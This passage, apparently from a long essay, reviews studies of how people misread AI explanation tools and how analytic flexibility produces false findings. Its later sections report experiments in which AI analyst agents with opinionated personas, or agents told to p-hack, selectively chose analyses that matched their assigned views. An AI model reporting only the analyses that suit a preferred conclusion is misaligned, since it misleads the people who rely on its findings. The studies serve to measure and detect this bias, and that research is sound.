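Ghassemi also co-wrote a recent study that seems more encouraging about doctors. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, later published in *Nature Medicine*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed skin photographs to 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. The public judged whether a mark was a melanoma or a harmless mole, while the doctors had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses. Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

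Among the public, written explanations made the model more persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

| What the public saw | Change in accuracy when the model was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction with heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Prediction with similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Prediction with written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

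In their written explanations, the clinicians usually applied real diagnostic criteria to ambiguous features and rarely invented anything. For one harmless but unusual mole that the model had classified as a melanoma, the explanation was that the two halves did not match, which is a standard warning sign.

Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors are resilient to bad advice. The lead author, Orson Xu, suggests in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the model against it, so they catch bad explanations.

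This may be right, but the result is weaker than it sounds because the doctors had very little accuracy to lose. Without the model, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, while the public started at 69.7% and could fall much further. A doctor who swapped one wrong diagnosis for another would also appear to have resisted.

To allow for the difference in difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, and more of the students than the doctors counted as deferring to the model. But the researchers counted people as deferring if they were right only on images that the model also got right, which includes people who ignored the model and got the other images wrong on their own. Some of the gap between students and doctors may therefore come from differences in their knowledge of skin disease.

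Doctors also seemed more deferential when they saw the model's answer before giving their own. With written explanations, seeing the model's answer first raised the share who counted as deferential by 19 percentage points. The study divided 153 doctors among eight conditions, so this difference amounts to only about four people, but the public showed a similar tendency. Hatherley and colleagues likewise recommend having clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the model's.

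Other evidence suggests that experienced doctors can be misled even on tasks they usually do well. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced, even though these specialists were reading the kind of image they knew best.

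## How data scientists and researchers read interpretability tools

Data scientists missed most of the mistakes that researchers planted for them to find, even though they should be much better than clinicians at spotting a pattern that comes from a mistake. Unlike the clinicians who saw heat maps, they have the whole dataset and can rerun the model. They also know how errors get into data.

### How SHAP divides credit

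SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution tools, borrows a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings fairly among its players. The features are the players, and the prediction is the winnings. Suppose a model predicts whether someone has a high income from their age and education, with these invented results:

| What the model has to go on | Predicted chance of a high income |
|---|---|
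| Neither feature | 24% |
| Age only | 34% |
| Education only | 44% |
| Both | 64% |

Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 points if it comes after education. SHAP averages over the possible orders:

credit for age = (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 points

credit for education = (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 points

Together these account for the 40-percentage-point difference between 24% and 64%. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the software uses faster methods to calculate the same averages exactly or estimate them.

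SHAP scores describe the model, even where it is wrong about the world. If a data error makes a model favour people aged 38, SHAP will correctly give those people a high score for age. If two features carry the same information, SHAP divides the score between them, so each looks less important than the information is.

### Planted errors in census data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could use interpretability tools to find everyday problems. They interviewed six data scientists about what usually goes wrong, then built those problems into an exercise with 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

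Eleven people who worked on machine learning at a large technology company explored the data and answered questions about it. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which, like the 2015 pneumonia model, gives each feature its own curve. Caruana worked on both this study and the pneumonia model.

| Problem | How it came up | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
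|---|---|---|
| Data go out of date | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
| A few examples are not enough to improve a model | A question asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 |
| Badly filled-in missing values | For 10% of high earners, the researchers replaced the age with 38, the average | 4 |
| Redundant features | Two features both recorded education | 3 |
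| Arbitrary categories | Working hours came in bands such as 30–60 | 3 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three names | 1 |

On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The questions nearly gave away the two problems that most participants noticed. For the other four, the researchers only asked how a feature was related to income, and participants noticed the problem in 11 of 44 chances. Those four are much closer to reviewing a surprising finding, because nobody tells the reviewer where to look.

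The false ages produced a spike in predicted income at 38. One participant accepted the spike without knowing the reason for it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with SHAP and concluded, "All's good!" The test used the same corrupted data, so it was likely to agree. Counting the people of each age in the data would have been more useful, because it would have shown far too many high earners aged exactly 38.

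### Charts with the names rearranged

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw the real charts. For the other half, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the importance charts so that the least important features appeared most important.

People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the unscrambled ones, especially if they used the GAM. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Few people in either group said they were suspicious of the data, the model or the tool. About two thirds of all survey respondents gave the model a high rating for deployment.

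With roughly 100 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations, so the scrambled charts may have made people slightly more reluctant to deploy the model. But reversing the importance ranking should have had a large effect if people were using it to decide.

Most participants seem to have relied on intuition and past experience instead. One wrote that the performance figures looked good and that they would deploy the model and see if it worked. This is understandable, since both models were right about 90% of the time on test data, but it means the charts were not working as a safeguard.

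Some participants wrote narratives to justify what they saw. One who had seen scrambled charts listed a person's college education, full-time job and marriage among the signs of a high income, and added that this "makes actual sense". Most facts in a census have some sensible connection to income, so they make sense in whatever order they appear. Another participant, who had seen the real charts, explained that widowed people earn more because they are likely to inherit assets. If the chart had shown the opposite, the participant could have said that many widowed people are retired. Kaur and colleagues did not count these narratives, so we don't know how often data scientists write them.

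Many participants were also explaining charts they could not read. At most 5.6% could accurately say what the score meant on any of the three kinds of chart, and about half did not understand the charts at all.

### What experience changes

In the survey, people who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately, had less confidence in the explanations and the model, and gave lower deployment ratings. However, Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the relationships with confidence were weak. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model was −0.27, so experience accounted for only about 7% of the variation.

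There were also exceptions. A participant with four years of experience saw the scrambled charts and reported no red flags, "as confirmed by the explanations". Another, with only two months of experience, worried about the spike in the late thirties and pointed out that the people in it would get older. Working out what else would have to be true is a good way to test a finding. If being 38 really raised people's incomes, most of them would have to lose the advantage soon afterwards.

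In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The experts usually started with their own hypotheses, used SHAP to check them and often wrote code to verify what it showed. The novices started from the SHAP charts and came up with stories to explain them. One suggested that passengers with expensive tickets survived because their part of the ship had more lifeboats.

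Another novice apparently misread or misremembered a SHAP chart as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, then thought that an individual prediction confirmed this. In fact, women were far more likely to survive.

The experts were sometimes sceptical of the wrong thing. Several noticed signs that the model had overfitted to unusual passengers, but blamed SHAP and used it less. Only two recognised that the problem was in the data or the model and that SHAP had helped to reveal it. Some experts also stopped consulting the charts once they had formed an impression, and relied on their intuition instead.

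On a ten-question quiz about the model and charts, novices scored 80.9% and experts 74.2%. With so few participants, this gap could easily be chance, and the quiz tested how well people read the charts, not whether they caught false findings. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so the experts were not veterans. The study is fairly good evidence that experience makes people more cautious about SHAP, but not that it makes them better at telling true patterns from false ones.

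### Answers that the chart does not contain

People can also understand everything a chart shows and still draw a false conclusion from it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. They saw three kinds of explanation for one applicant and answered the same four questions about each, though no single explanation contained all the answers.

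When the chart didn't answer a question, the participants rarely said so. They made an assumption about how the chart worked and based an answer on it. For example, one person saw that three features had lowered the applicant's score and concluded that those features' values were too low. That may be right for the share of bills paid on time, but a feature can also lower a score because its value is too high, as with the number of missed payments.

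All nine participants also misread curves that each showed how the score would change if one feature changed. They assumed that the feature with the steepest or most striking curve had mattered most to the current score. But a feature can have a steep curve even if its current value is ordinary and has barely affected the applicant's score.

Showing all the explanations together did not reliably fix these mistakes. One participant worked out a ranking from the curves, saw that the importance scores seemed to match it, and took this as proof that the curves showed importance. The participant had misread the curves and treated a second explanation of the same prediction as independent support for that misreading.

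Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Six of the ten questions could not be answered from the chart the participant saw, and every question offered the option "cannot tell from this explanation". Some participants had practised with a chatbot beforehand, but nobody could use it during the test.

| Help before the test | Unanswerable questions recognised, importance scores | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves |
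|---|---|---|
| A brief note on what the chart shows | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that explained what the chart could not show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that also offered a chart with the answer | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who had used the full chatbot also did better on the questions that had answers, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. The results suggest that teams should tell reviewers what a chart cannot show, as well as how to read it. Most participants knew little about AI, so the study does not show whether experience would help.

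### Explanations made of random numbers

A good way to measure how much an explanation helps is to compare it with a meaningless one. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter did this in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), with 796 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices, and tried to pick which model in each pair would be more accurate on new listings. In each pair, one model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The new listings were all in New York, so the New York model was the right choice.

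Participants saw each model's prediction and error for one listing, with a bar chart of feature importance. The scores came from SHAP, from one of two simple models (ridge or lasso regression), or from a random number generator. One version of the data had 19 features and the other had eight more.

| Source of the importance scores | Correct, 19 features | Correct, 27 features | Correct overall |
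|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

An accuracy of 60.2% looks far too high for random scores, which contain no information. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people with no other information to use picked the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, though the instructions warned them that this could mislead. That strategy would have been right for five of the ten listings in the smaller dataset and six of the ten in the larger one, which matches the results for random scores almost exactly.

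SHAP's best result, 69.5%, was nearly 20 points better than guessing, but about half of that improvement also appeared with random scores. Even the remaining nine points may overstate SHAP's advantage over the simpler methods, because the two models behind its charts differed much more in accuracy than the ridge or lasso pairs did. That may have made the better model easier to spot.

Participants were mostly novices. Dinu and colleagues accounted for their experience with computing and data in the analysis, but do not report whether that experience helped.

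### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

A reviewer seldom knows which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some image models to use a shortcut, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and checked that adding it to an image changed the model's answer. Then they asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts.

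| What participants saw with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Judging by median ratings, the heat maps and concept scores made people somewhat warier of the shortcut models, but without a warning the median never fell below the middle of the scale. Only the group that had both a warning and concept scores rejected the shortcut models. Concept scores measure how much a model depends on ideas that someone has named in advance, so they are most useful to a person who already suspects a problem.

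About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, but the main results do not separate them from the others and so do not show whether experience helped.

Adebayo and colleagues also found, in tests on X-rays and dog photographs, that heat maps often highlighted a tag even when the model did not rely on it. Someone who sees a highlighted tag should therefore edit the image to test whether the model relies on it, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on X-rays.

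*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful about these tools. It proposes another way to evaluate them and argues that some may reveal unknown shortcuts. This is compatible with the user study, because an explanation of a flawed model may differ measurably from an explanation of a sound one even though a reviewer who has only the flawed model cannot compare the two.

### Labels for parts of a random network

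Some researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network, where the parts have no names. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the activity of one layer of a model from a much larger set of units, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope each unit will respond to one recognisable thing, such as legal language, so that they can label the unit.

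Researchers often have tens of thousands of units to label, too many to do by hand, so they usually have a language model do it. The model reads passages that activated a unit and writes a label. To score the label, a language model then uses it to judge which marked words in other passages really activated the unit. This is better than checking whether the label sounds plausible, because a plausible label can still score badly.

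Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They also ran it on versions with random parameters, which had learned nothing. In the largest model, the labels scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. When they gave the trained model a new random code for each word every time the word appeared, the scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring could detect when there was nothing to label.

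The labels for the random networks may well be accurate. A random network scrambles its input but still carries information about which word it was given, and a unit that responds to one word is easy to label. But an accurate label doesn't show that the network learned the idea in the label. Similarly, the tumour signature did predict survival, but it mostly measured size. If labels score equally well on trained and random networks, a good score has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the claim that the network learned something.

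Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In the trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they represented more abstract ideas. In the random models, units in later layers still mostly responded to one word or a few. A researcher reading the labels might therefore notice that those from a random network were unusually simple, but the experiment did not test whether people would notice this.

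Heap and colleagues also stress that the result does not mean sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They changed their paper's title from *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* to one that more clearly identifies the scores as the problem. The gap between trained and random networks was also wider in smaller models. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. A random baseline from one setting may not apply to another, as with gene signatures in different cancers.

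Other researchers are continuing these tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which cites Heap and colleagues, asks whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines.

### Dead salmon in neural networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with methods common at the time, without correcting for multiple testing. Some spots in its brain appeared to respond to the photographs.

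*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers who study neural networks have the same problem. Its demonstration ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random parameters. Several measures of the model's activity correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on that activity could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

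Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations, but the classifier is a harder problem. Its success could be genuine, because a random network still carries information about words such as "wonderful" and "boring". The right comparison is therefore with the same classifier trained on a random network, rather than with chance.

The paper recommends making this comparison routine, and it need not cost much. Suppose a researcher runs the same analysis on B random versions of a network. The smallest p-value the test can give, when the real network beats every random one, is

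p = 1 / (B + 1)

With 20 random versions, this is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Some versions need no retraining and only one run of the model.

An explanation should fit the trained network better than it fits a random one, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. Suppose a network has two separate pathways, either of which can produce the right answer. One researcher switches off the first pathway, sees no change and concludes that it does nothing. Another switches off everything except the first pathway, sees that the network still works and concludes that this pathway does the job. Each experiment would give the same result if repeated, and neither explanation would fit a random network, yet both are wrong. Switching off each pathway separately and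 then both together would show that either one is enough.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not always settle the matter either, since the two pathways could be equally simple. In such cases, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. It does not apply these standards to exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with hypotheses. That exception is sensible, but when other researchers repeat a label that was proposed as a hypothesis, they can easily present it as fact, as happened with the explanation of the asthma rule.

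## Searching many analyses before anything is explained

Analysts have almost as much freedom in how they analyse data as experts have in how they explain the results. Before an expert sees a finding, analysts have decided which records to leave out, how to measure the outcome and which other variables to adjust for. Other reasonable decisions might have produced a different finding, or none at all, but the expert usually sees only the result of the decisions the analysts made.

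### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that this problem affects even honest researchers who run only one test, not only those who try one analysis after another until something works.

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is nothing to find. The calculation assumes that the researcher would have run the same test on any data. But researchers often settle the details after looking at the data, and different data would have led them to a different test. Gelman and Loken write such a test as

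T(y; φ(y))

where y is the data and φ is the set of choices behind the analysis, such as whom to exclude. The p-value is only correct if the choices do not depend on y.

Their example is an imaginary study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better or worse on a maths test depending on whether the questions are about health care or the military. The researcher expects the topic to matter, and many patterns would fit that expectation.

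| Pattern in the data | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The effect appears only in men | Men are more ideological |
| The effect appears only in women | Women are more sensitive to context |
| Men and women differ on the health-care questions but not the military ones | Health care is the hotter political issue |

Suppose the topic makes no difference, but the researcher would report an effect in either sex. If each sex has a 5% chance of showing a significant effect by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. With ten independent patterns to choose from, the chance is about 40%. The researcher may still run only one test, after looking at the averages to see which one is worth running. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, explains that the analyses not run count as extra tests because the researcher might run them if the study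 were repeated on a new sample.

Gelman and Loken also discuss two real papers, published in the same psychology journal in 2013. One reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility, and the other that fertility affected how women planned to vote. The clothing study compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. The voting study compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Each team found a significant result with its own rule. The clothing researchers replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis and that their choice of days was standard in the field. Gelman and Loken accept what the researchers say about their intentions, but point out that the voting study's rule would have seemed just as standard if it had fit the data better.

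A researcher could also reply that a paper should report whatever the data show, so of course different data would have led to a different paper. Gelman and Loken sympathise with this, but a researcher who takes this line can no longer use the p-value as evidence that the pattern is more than luck. (Researchers can avoid the problem by preregistering, which means publishing their analysis plan before they see the data.)

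The argument's weak point is that nobody can observe what a team would have done with other data. The argument shows that a p-value may be misleading, but not by how much.

### Hypotheses that arrive after the results

Forking paths are easy to confuse with p-hacking and HARKing. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, which affects the result that gets reported. HARKing, as Kerr (1998) defined it, means presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if the researcher had held it all along. It affects only the account of where the hypothesis came from, and a researcher can do either one without the other.

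HARKing is common. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* (Rubin, 2017) lists six surveys of psychologists and management researchers, in which between 27% and 58% admitted to doing it at least once. The average was 43%, and the true figure is probably higher, because people tend to under-report practices they think others disapprove of.

Rubin doesn't think HARKing is always harmful. A researcher who has seen a result can safely use an existing hypothesis from the literature, because that hypothesis does not depend on the result. Leaving out a failed hypothesis does little harm if the hypothesis has no bearing on the paper's conclusions. HARKing is risky when the researcher builds a new hypothesis from the result.

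In *The costs of HARKing*, Rubin gives an example in which students who eat an apple every day end up in a better mood than students who don't. The researcher searches the literature and learns that vitamin C improves mood and that apples are rich in vitamin C. These facts imply that apples should improve mood, and readers can check both without relying on the new result. Rubin calls this a post hoc prediction.

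Kerr objected that hindsight bias may make it impossible to judge how likely a hypothesis seemed before the result. Rubin replies that scientists have to publish their reasons, so the bias can't secretly distort the public argument, even though it may distort what they privately believe. Rubin accepts that a flexible theorist could find a hypothesis to fit any result, but thinks this matters less than it seems because scientists ask how well a hypothesis explains a result, not just whether it can.

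This is a good defence of publishing the argument, but the argument is hard for readers to judge because they know the result too. Fischhoff's students could not set aside an ending they had read, even when he asked them to. Rubin concedes that hindsight may guide which facts a researcher looks up. If apples had made students gloomier, the researcher would have searched for different facts, and readers would never see the ones that pointed the other way.

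The apple example also involves a search, since the researcher measured a variety of outcomes and only mood improved. Rubin reasonably treats undisclosed testing as a separate fault from HARKing, but a reader of the finished paper has to deal with both at once.

### Many teams with the same data

Researchers can't observe what one team would have done with other data, but they can have many teams analyse the same data. In a 2018 study, 29 teams tested whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for welfare, and their results ranged from large negative to large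 positive effects. When the researchers tried to trace this variation to the teams' choices, 95.2% of it remained unexplained, according to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026). *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a brain-imaging study in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses and no two prepared the images in the same way.

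Some of the disagreement was about what the question meant. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the immigration data included several measures of immigration and six of support for welfare, so the teams were really testing several hypotheses. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* describes a re-analysis of the football study that found four different interpretations of its question. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that their study imitated a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Either way, someone who reads a single team's report gets one answer and seldom learns what other questions the team could have asked.

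### AI agents with opinions

Human teams rarely record the analyses they discard. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) avoided this problem by giving the work to AI agents and logging everything the agents did.

They chose four disputed questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, short descriptions of a scientist's views placed in an agent's instructions. One immigration persona described a scientist who wanted much tougher laws and believed that immigration generally undermines support for welfare. The other described a scientist who wanted looser laws and believed that immigration may even increase support. Both personas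 came with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, but none to reach a particular result.

Each agent worked through ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results so far and decided what to try next. At the end it picked one of its 100 models as its main finding. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each persona on each question, which gave 160 reports. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

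On all four questions, the agents' findings tended to match their personas. For immigration, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, or two percentage points of support for welfare for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. This gap was about 72% as large as the 0.028 gap between human teams with opposing views. The agents' gap in statistical significance was about nine times as large as the human one.

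The human figure is less settled than this comparison suggests. It comes from a later re-analysis of 42 of the immigration teams, but Bertran and colleagues cite the original study as evidence that researchers' prior beliefs were not strongly associated with their results.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, so that any link between immigration and attitudes could only be a coincidence. The gap between the two personas shrank to 0.008 but did not disappear, so the agents could still find support for opposite views in data with no real link.

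In the logs, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap widened over the next nine rounds as they tried different kinds of analysis, and widened again when they chose which model to report. One of the most influential choices was whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants already living in a country or by the number arriving, both of which are reasonable. The first measure tended to give negative results and the second positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration persona used arrivals more often, while their opponents preferred the existing population.

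### Two explanations of the same negative estimate

Two agents with opposing personas ran essentially the same simple analysis, which pooled people from every country, and both estimated that immigration had a small negative effect on support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration persona took this as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support. The other agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning countries with more immigrants may differ in other ways that affect attitudes, so it decided to compare each country with itself over time instead.

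Any good social scientist might raise the standard objection to the pooled analysis. But it applies equally to a positive estimate, and an agent hoping for a negative one would have had a reason to raise it if the estimate had been positive. Dunbar's molecular biologists were selective in the same way, looking for contamination mainly after unexpected results.

The second agent's objection kept the search going. The agent was not simply picking a method that would give it the answer it wanted, because comparing countries with themselves made a positive result slightly less likely across all the analyses in the experiment. But an agent that rejects only the estimates it doesn't want will tend to end up with one it does, even if every objection it raises is sound.

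### What the reviewers judged

Miao and colleagues had the reports reviewed to see whether the opposing conclusions came from bad statistics. After another agent had repaired some errors, a second AI system passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). People with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field also reviewed 40 of the reports, three people per report. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of them (78%), although the average reviewer passed 69%. Reports from opposing personas passed the AI review at similar rates.

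These figures don't measure whether the findings made sense, because the reviewers were judging methods. They read a summary of each analysis that covered the data, measures, adjustments and statistical model, and decided whether a competent researcher could defend it as one reasonable way to answer the question. Their instructions were not to fail an analysis just because they would have chosen differently. Most of them probably judged this correctly, but their judgments could not reveal a search, because they did not see the other 99 models from which an agent had picked the one it liked.

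The reviews are not very strong evidence that the methods were sound, either. The AI agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports (70%). If one reviewer passes 86% of reports and another 78%, they will agree about 70% of the time even if their verdicts are unrelated.

Bertran and colleagues gave their reviewer much more information. They used four language models to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the red-card dataset. They told some agents that the hypothesis was plausible, told others that it was implausible, and instructed others to look for analyses that supported it. The most extreme instructions encouraged p-hacking. An AI auditor then read the full record of each run, including the code and intermediate results.

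The auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which agents were told to seek support, but only 21% to 23% of the others. Having the full record probably helped, since the auditor could see an agent searching. Rejecting these runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not eliminate them. Depending on the dataset, agents told to p-hack supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible.

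In this experiment, opinions alone made only a modest difference, which seems to conflict with the results of Miao and colleagues. One likely reason is that Miao's agents also barely differed in the earlier rounds, and drifted apart over ten rounds that each began with a reminder of the agent's perspective. Fixing in advance the exact quantity to estimate, as Bertran and colleagues did, probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps under the same restriction. The two teams also used different models and questions, so the reason remains uncertain.

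### Peer review among agents

Reviewers could also reduce disagreement by steering analysts towards better methods. Gao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, with 150 agents and six hypotheses about trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

The agents disagreed widely at first. Those that measured trading volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both can be true because share prices rose. An expert who saw only the rise could attribute it to the popularity of index funds, and one who saw only the fall could say that investors had learned to hold on to their shares.

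Each agent then received a written review from another AI and revised its work. In response, 42% of the agents changed what they measured, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. Across the six hypotheses, 28% of agents moved towards the middle of the range and 36% moved away from it.

Finally, the agents read the five highest-rated reports. Agents using the same type of measure then got much more similar results, mostly because they copied the reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for the swap. Agreement among agents that have read one another's work adds little evidence, just as a junior doctor's opinion adds little after a senior colleague has spoken.

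Gao and Xiao point out that they tried only one round of review with simple instructions, and a better system might do more. It is also unclear whether reviewers should want agents to agree, since neither measure of volume is wrong. None of the three experiments measured how often an expert would find the agents' results plausible.

### The m-value

A reader who can't see the search can still ask how unusual its result is. Miao and colleagues propose a measure of this called the m-value, short for multiverse value. It compares a reported result with the results of other acceptable analyses of the same data:

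m = 2 × min[P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)]

Here t₀ is the reported result, and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones. If 15 of 1,000 acceptable analyses give results at least as far out in the same tail as the reported result, then m = 2 × 0.015 = 0.03. The doubling allows for results equally extreme in the other direction, as in a two-sided p-value. Unlike a p-value, which describes how a result might vary if you repeated one analysis on new data, an m-value describes how it might vary if you ran other analyses on the data you have.

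Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for the immigration question by pooling the models tried by agents with either persona and by a third group with no stated opinion. After review, 4,392 models remained, and the total cost was about $100. They compared the models by z-score, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. A z-score above about 2 or below about −2 counts as significant. The middle 95% of the models had z-scores between −5.3 and 2.9, so the same data could support a strong negative effect or a clear positive one.

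One human team had reported a z-score of −12.2, which taken alone is overwhelming evidence because chance would almost never produce it. But the result had an m-value of 0.03, so very few of the other acceptable analyses gave a similar result.

If the human analyses had been random draws from the agents' set, about 5% of them would have had m-values below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and among the statistically significant human analyses it was 40%. Miao and colleagues read this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. That may be right, but human analyses could also fall in the tails of the agents' distribution because they use methods that agents rarely try. About a fifth of them used a type of model that the agents never used. The 42 teams also reported 897 analyses, an average of about 21 each, so they were not simply reporting one preferred analysis and leaving out the rest.

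An m-value depends on which analyses are in the comparison set. Suppose someone adds 500 more acceptable analyses to the 1,000 in the example, and 30 of them lie in the same tail as the reported result. The tail now holds 45 of 1,500 analyses, and m doubles to 0.06, although neither the data nor the reported result has changed. Agents may also omit whole approaches. All 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's experiment fitted a trend line, while 58% of the human teams in the study it was based on had used an approach that no agent tried. Miao and colleagues rebuilt their set with another company's agents and got very similar m-values, but agents from different companies may miss the same approaches.

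Gao and Xiao tried to make the choice of which analyses to include less arbitrary. In their system, one agent lists the possible choices and another rules out the invalid ones before anyone sees an estimate. They applied it to ten published papers from a management journal. In nine papers, most of the remaining analyses matched the direction of the main result, but most were also statistically significant in only two. The papers mostly did not mention the choices that could overturn their conclusions. The ten papers were not a random sample, and the agents sometimes used stricter tests than the original researchers, so these results do not show that the papers were wrong.

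A finding with a low m-value can still be true, because the best analysis may be one that few people think of. A false finding can also have a high m-value. In the COPD trial whose groups were swapped, nearly any sensible analysis would have shown that the programme worked, so the false result would have looked typical.

### How a search and an explanation compound

A significant result is weak evidence if the analyst had many chances to get one, and an expert's explanation of it is also weak evidence if experts can explain most false findings. A significant result with an expert explanation can therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks.

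Suppose there is nothing to find, and an analyst can choose among k independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a significant result. The analyst reports the first result that is both significant and explainable. If experts can explain a share e of false findings, the chance of ending up with something to report is

1 − (1 − 0.05e)ᵏ

| Analyses to choose from | Experts can explain 20% of false findings | Experts can explain 80% of false findings |
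|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 33.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 87.0% |

With only one analysis, strict experts reject nearly every false finding. With 50 analyses, they let a false finding through about 40% of the time. They are no less strict, but having more findings to judge makes it more likely that at least one will make sense to them.

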